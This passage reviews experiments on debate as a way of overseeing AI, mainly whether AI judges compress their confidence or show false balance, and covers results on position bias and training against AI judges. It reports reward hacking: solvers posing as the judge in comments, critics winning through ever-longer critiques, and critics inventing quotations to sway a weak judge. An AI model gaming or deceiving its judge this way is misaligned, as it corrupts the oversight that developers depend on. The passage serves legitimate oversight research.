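To detect false balance, an experiment of this kind would also need to vary how often the AI is right and tell the judges its record. If false balance is a problem, a debate should pull judges' credence below what the record justifies, even when the arguments favour the AI's answer. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people who had read both arguments shifted their credence, on average, about as far as a 75% record justified, but 75% is close enough to 50% that this mistake would be hard to see. If the adviser were right 95% of the time, a judge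 who drifted back towards 50% would fall much further below the justified credence.

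## Language models as judges

Language models are good subjects for testing false balance because they can often answer correctly before a debate begins. A judge that is right 85% of the time on its own could become much less accurate if two equally long arguments made it treat the question as open. In experiments from 2024 to 2026, several AI judges became less accurate after reading debates. But the judge that lost the most accuracy favoured whichever argument came first, and its confidence stayed high throughout, whereas compression would have lowered it.

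### Why developers use AI judges

Recent experiments that train models through debate usually use another model as the judge. In a post about their August 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues explain that an AI agent's single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), which people can't read quickly enough to supply rewards. They expect developers to use each generation of AI systems to judge the next, while people write the rules of the debates and audit the results.

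AI judges also suit experiments. A researcher can put the same question to the same model with and without the arguments, whereas a person who has read a debate can't then answer as if they hadn't. Researchers can collect many more decisions from AI judges, too. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 decisions by AI judges, compared with 507 by people. But the answer may have been in the model's training data, so the model may reach the correct verdict after a debate without having relied on the debate.

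### Debate against answering alone, 2024

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) presented the first broad comparison. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was both the debater and the single adviser. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They answered 128 questions from each of nine collections, some about an article that only the debaters could read and others about mathematics, logic or science with nothing hidden from the judges. One collection included images, so only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge it.

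Debate beat consultancy on every type of question when the adviser's answer was assigned at random. Debate compared less favourably with a judge that answered the question directly.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, hidden article | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
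| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On the questions about articles, every judge did best when it could read the article. Debate was therefore a useful way to pass on information, but it lost some of it.

Hearing a capable case for each side made Gemini 1.5 Pro a less accurate judge when nothing was hidden from it. Of the results, this one looks most like false balance. The judge was the same model as the debaters, so they had no knowledge it lacked, and it often had a sound answer of its own. But Kenton and colleagues recorded verdicts, which compression alone can't change.

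Another possible cause is that the judges often preferred an answer because of its position, and did so more in debates than in the other formats. The researchers also suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions directly but gives them little practice at judging debates. One round of debate worked about as well as three. Asking a judge to reason in writing before its verdict either made no significant difference to its accuracy or reduced it, perhaps because a weak judge then relied on its own reasoning and ignored better arguments from the debaters.

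### When the AI chooses its side

Kenton and colleagues also estimated what happens when the AI argues for the answer it prefers, without running any new debates. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly and treated its answer as the one it preferred. For open consultancy, they kept only the sessions in which the adviser had been randomly assigned that answer. For open debate, they used the existing debates and labelled the debater with that answer the protagonist. Gemini's answers were right on 88% of the questions about articles, 84% of those with nothing hidden and 71% of those with images.

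A single adviser convinced the judges about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. In open debate, judges accepted the protagonist's right answers a little less often but rejected its wrong ones much more often. The human judges of claims about COVID-19 showed the same trade-off.

The judges were also worse at catching an adviser's own mistakes than at catching wrong answers assigned to it at random. Kenton and colleagues think this is because the model made its mistakes on harder questions. If so, the COVID-19 experiment's break-even point of about 70% is based on mistakes that were unusually easy to catch. But harder questions could also lower accuracy in debates.

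Nobody told the judges which answer the AI had chosen or how often its choices were right. In open debate, they read the same transcripts as in ordinary debate, and the label showing the AI's choice was added afterwards. Because the AI's choice is usually right, the results show how much useful information the judges lacked, but not how they would have used it.

As in the earlier example of a model that was right 80% of the time, a judge could combine the protagonist's record with the debate. On questions with nothing hidden, a judge who knew the protagonist was right 84% of the time should reject its answer only if the debate favoured the other answer by more than 5.25 to 1. The threshold is 7.3 to 1 for questions about articles and 2.4 to 1 for questions with images. A judge who follows this rule will never catch a mistake if no debate is that convincing.

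A direct test would be to show judges the same transcripts with and without a sentence giving the AI's choice and its record, and then compare the judges' Brier scores.

### Eight judges that mostly knew the answer, 2026

The AI-judge experiments that Carro and colleagues published in October 2026 come closer to the test missing from the human experiments, because many of the judges started with well-founded opinions. The debates were between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and came from the set that the human participants read. The judges were eight less capable models, which, like the human participants, gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after the debate. Each debate appeared in two versions, one with the true side's arguments first and one with the false side's first.

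| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma-3-4B's loss were statistically significant. GPT-5.2 abandoned two of the 168 answers it had right before the debate and corrected 13 of the 30 it had wrong.

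After the debate, Gemma chose the first argument about 70% of the time, regardless of which side was true. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the true side came first and 27.3% when the true side came second, so its overall accuracy was close to a coin toss. Compression, or coming to see the two sides as equal, doesn't explain this pattern, because it can't push accuracy as low as 27% and Gemma's confidence stayed above 93 out of 100 in every version of the experiment.

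Llama-3.1-8B also chose the first argument about 70% of the time, though it was better at recognising the true one. Presenting each debate in both orders evens out this bias on average but doesn't improve individual verdicts. The problem could be worse in training, where a judge like this may reward the solver for going first if the solver always speaks before the critic.

The fall in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy is harder to explain. It abandoned 17 of 162 right answers and corrected only 5 of 28 wrong ones, while its average confidence fell from 86.0 to 84.7. A drop in confidence is consistent with compression, but this one is tiny. Claude's accuracy also fell with a single adviser, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so the presence of an opponent is unlikely to be the cause. The average confidence of the other four commercial models barely changed.

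### Judges with an assigned belief

Models that already know most of the answers can't show how debate affects a judge who is wrong. Carro and colleagues therefore also gave each judge a belief of its own, by writing one of the general statements from the human experiment into its instructions. Half of these beliefs were true and half false. The instructions also told the judge to revise its belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

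| Judge and assigned belief | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, true | 91.4% | 93.4% | 86.6 | 82.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, false | 13.1% | 8.1% | 82.8 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5.2, true | 86.4% | 99.5% | 86.6 | 80.3 |
| GPT-5.2, false | 16.7% | 5.6% | 77.2 | 75.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, true | 97.0% | 100% | 97.9 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, false | 3.5% | 20.2% | 94.3 | 87.8 |

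If two-sided arguments persuaded judges that a question was open, judges given true beliefs should have become less accurate and those given false beliefs more accurate. The opposite happened with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, whose verdicts moved further towards the belief they had been given. Claude's changes in the table are small enough to be chance, but its verdicts moved the same way when Carro and colleagues asked about a related statement that the debate had not covered. Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate whichever belief it was given. This doesn't fit the prediction either, since its accuracy rose from 97% to 100% when the belief was true.

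A single adviser did move Claude's accuracy towards 50%. Accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when Claude's belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when it was false, because the adviser argued for the true statement half the time and Claude often agreed with the adviser. An experimenter who saw only this shift could mistake deference to one speaker for the effect of hearing two.

The confidence ratings fit compression better. They fell in every group, including those that became more accurate. GPT-5.2 with a true belief is the clearest case. Before the debate, it was right 86.4% of the time and rated its confidence at 86.6. Afterwards, it was right 99.5% of the time but rated its confidence at only 80.3. If these ratings are probabilities, the debate turned a well-calibrated judge into one that was underconfident by 19 points.

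There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. When GPT-5.2 had no assigned belief, its accuracy also rose after debates but its confidence stayed at 87%. The instruction to hold a belief and stay open to revising it may therefore have lowered the ratings. Also, when its assigned belief was false, the same judge gave the wrong answer 94% of the time and was still 75% confident. A developer who raised all of its ratings to undo the compression would make it even more confident in those wrong answers.

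In related tests, judges on panels were 10.0 points more confident when their answer matched their assigned belief, but only 3.5 points more confident when it was right. Judges assigned false beliefs were usually more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. This is a more serious fault than compression, which leaves a judge's credences in the right order.

The panel tests also show that discussion between judges can cause a drift towards the middle, which the debates did not. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the accuracy of judges with true beliefs rose from 91.2% to 97.1% after the debate, then fell to 84.7% after discussion. The accuracy of judges with false beliefs fell from 10.9% to 3.9%, then rose to 15.3%. Conformity seems to have been the cause, because judges in the minority changed their answers about three times as often as those in the majority. Requiring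 the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

### What the critic has to know, 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares a debater with a judge by their general benchmark results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal use a more specific measure in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), which examines whether debate gives a weaker judge more accurate reward labels for a stronger model's work.

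The stronger model wrote a solution to a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which requires inferring a rule from examples. Another copy of the model acted as critic and decided for itself whether to agree with the solution. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and labelled the solution correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, only the model that wrote the solution argued.

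The researchers scored the labels with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that calls everything correct therefore can't score well. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had done some of their own checking.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score with critic | Judge did its own checking, without and with critic |
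|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

The first three gains were statistically significant, though the gain for Qwen3.5-122B halved to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones in those three pairs, and about equally good in the other two.

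The critic had to be better at checking solutions than this particular judge. Being better at checking solutions than at writing them was not enough, because that was true of the stronger model in all five pairs. The need for a better checker would also explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro gained nothing in 2024 from judging debates between two copies of itself when no information was hidden from the judge.

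In the two pairs without a gain, the judges also checked much less once a critic had joined in, and tended to summarise what the two speakers had claimed. This resembles a reporter quoting both sides instead of finding out which is right, and is perhaps the closest an AI judge has come to the habits behind false balance. But the judges' scores did not fall, so it is hard to say that this did any harm. The experiment had only five pairs, and weak critics and unchecked claims occurred together, so it can't show which of the two prevented a gain.

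In the three successful pairs, adding a critic made the judge better at telling incorrect solutions from correct ones, rather than more doubtful in general. The share of incorrect solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed roughly the same. By contrast, the mock jurors who came to distrust all expert testimony would have accepted fewer bad studies, but also fewer good ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had been too strict beforehand, and most of its changed verdicts went from rejecting a correct solution to accepting it.

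This format avoids one cause of false balance. The critic is free to agree, so its disagreement is evidence that something is wrong.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and letting the two sides reply to each other changed few verdicts. In the successful pairs, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's, so the judges may largely have adopted the critic's view. That works well when the critic's goal is accuracy, but training can change that goal.

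### Training against an AI judge, 2026

The main results on training come from the August 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. On mathematics problems it had not trained on, the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the true answers.

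The steadier accuracy matters more than the modest gain of two percentage points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Without the critic, the solver hacked the judge by adding comments in which it posed as the judge or the opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

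In early runs without a length limit, the critic also hacked the judge by writing longer and longer critiques. It soon won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques over a set limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They warn that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless developers restrict the debaters. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

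In these early runs, the judge voted against nearly every solution, including the correct ones. This went well beyond false balance, since a judge that gave both sides equal credit would have voted for the critic about half the time. The researchers blame the judge's preference for longer critiques.

Training also removed the advantage of letting the critic agree with the solver. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions but was rewarded for votes against the solver. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. The judge then saw an objection to almost every solution, as it would have if sides had been assigned at random, so an objection was little evidence that a solution was wrong. Some critiques identified real gaps in the reasoning, while others quibbled about the wording of the problem.

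Kenton and colleagues partly accept this. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty, and they discard the critic after training because only the solver's first answer matters. On that view, one-sided critiques are fine as long as the judge can still tell which solutions are right.

They also tested a weaker judge, with its private reasoning turned off and its visible response limited to under fifty words. The critic learned to invent quotations and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem, and it easily swayed this judge. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level the normal judge had reached with a critic alone. Replies had made no difference with the normal judge, so they may be worth adding mainly when the judge is weak.

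### Can a compressed judge still train a model to be honest?

Compression shrinks the reward for honesty without reversing it, and some common training methods restore the lost margin automatically.

One such method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same question, and the method scores each attempt by comparing its reward with those of the others:

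score = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If the judge compresses its credences uniformly, keeping only a fraction *k* of each one's distance from 50%, every difference from the average is multiplied by *k*. The standard deviation is too, so this method's scores stay the same as long as nothing else varies.

In practice, rewards also contain noise, and rescaling enlarges the noise along with the signal. For example, Kenton and colleagues collected eight votes on each exchange. Suppose each vote goes to the solver with a probability equal to the judge's credence that the solution is correct. With invented credences of 0.90 for a correct solution and 0.10 for an incorrect one, the incorrect one will almost never receive more votes. If compression changes these figures to 0.60 and 0.40, the incorrect solution receives more votes 14% of the time and ties another 14%.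 The developer then needs more votes or more training steps.

The compression would disappear if the judge voted the same way every time, because a credence of 0.60 would then produce eight votes out of eight. So whether compression matters depends on how the developer turns the judge's opinion into a reward.

A mathematical result supports the worry about speed. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training can be extremely slow when rewards vary little, even if the reward model is perfectly accurate. A less accurate reward model whose rewards vary more can then produce better results in the same time. Compression with *k* at 0.25 cuts the variance of the rewards to a sixteenth. A developer who doesn't rescale them could therefore get worse results from an accurate judge with compressed rewards than from a less accurate judge whose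 rewards vary more.

The more important question is whether a judge still ranks solutions correctly once a model is training against its ratings. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) studied this in a setting without debate. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics with GRPO, using judges of different sizes that could not see the correct answers. Before training, he measured how often each judge would rate a randomly chosen correct solution above an incorrect one. This measure, AUC, depends only on the order of the ratings, so compression does not affect it.

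Judges with a higher AUC were generally fooled less. The correlation between AUC and how deeply the model eventually hacked the judge was −0.69 across 12 pairs of model and judge. The smaller model's results show how much difference the judge made:

| Judge | AUC | Answers the judge accepted, before and after | Answers that were correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% |
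| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 60%, 91% | 33%, 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 62%, 100% | 33%, 2% |

Wang had put the judges' ratings on a similar scale before training, and GRPO rescaled the rewards again, so compression is unlikely to explain these differences. AUC doesn't fully explain them either, since the last two judges had nearly the same AUC but different results. Even the best judge in the table only prevented a decline, but rewarding this model for correct answers did not clearly improve it in such a short run, so a flat result is only weak evidence against the judge.

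Kenton and colleagues' test with a weakened judge provides similar but only indirect evidence, because their judge was less accurate rather than compressed. When the solver could reply, the weakened judge's verdicts started out less accurate than the normal judge's but deteriorated at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how quickly a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start, although a worse judge does slow training.

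They also instructed the solver to give wrong answers, to see whether the rewards would overcome the instruction. The solver learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual, even with the weakened judge. This is encouraging because it suggests an imperfect judge can still reward honest work more than deception. But solving the problem was probably the easiest way to win, and a mathematics problem has a definite answer. On a question where the false answer is easier to defend, the same rewards might favour it.

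The assumption that a judge ranks answers correctly is therefore the weak point. Gemma-3-4B's verdicts depended heavily on which argument came first, and judges with false beliefs were more confident in their wrong answers. Rescaling the rewards would give such errors more weight. Capital letters or a longer critique could also change a compressed judge's verdict more easily.

A developer could measure the effect of compression by training two copies of a model against the same judge and, for one of them, shrinking the judge's ratings toward 50% by a known factor. Repeating this with and without rescaled rewards would show how much compression slows training. It would also show whether a judge is easier to hack when its ratings are close to 50%.
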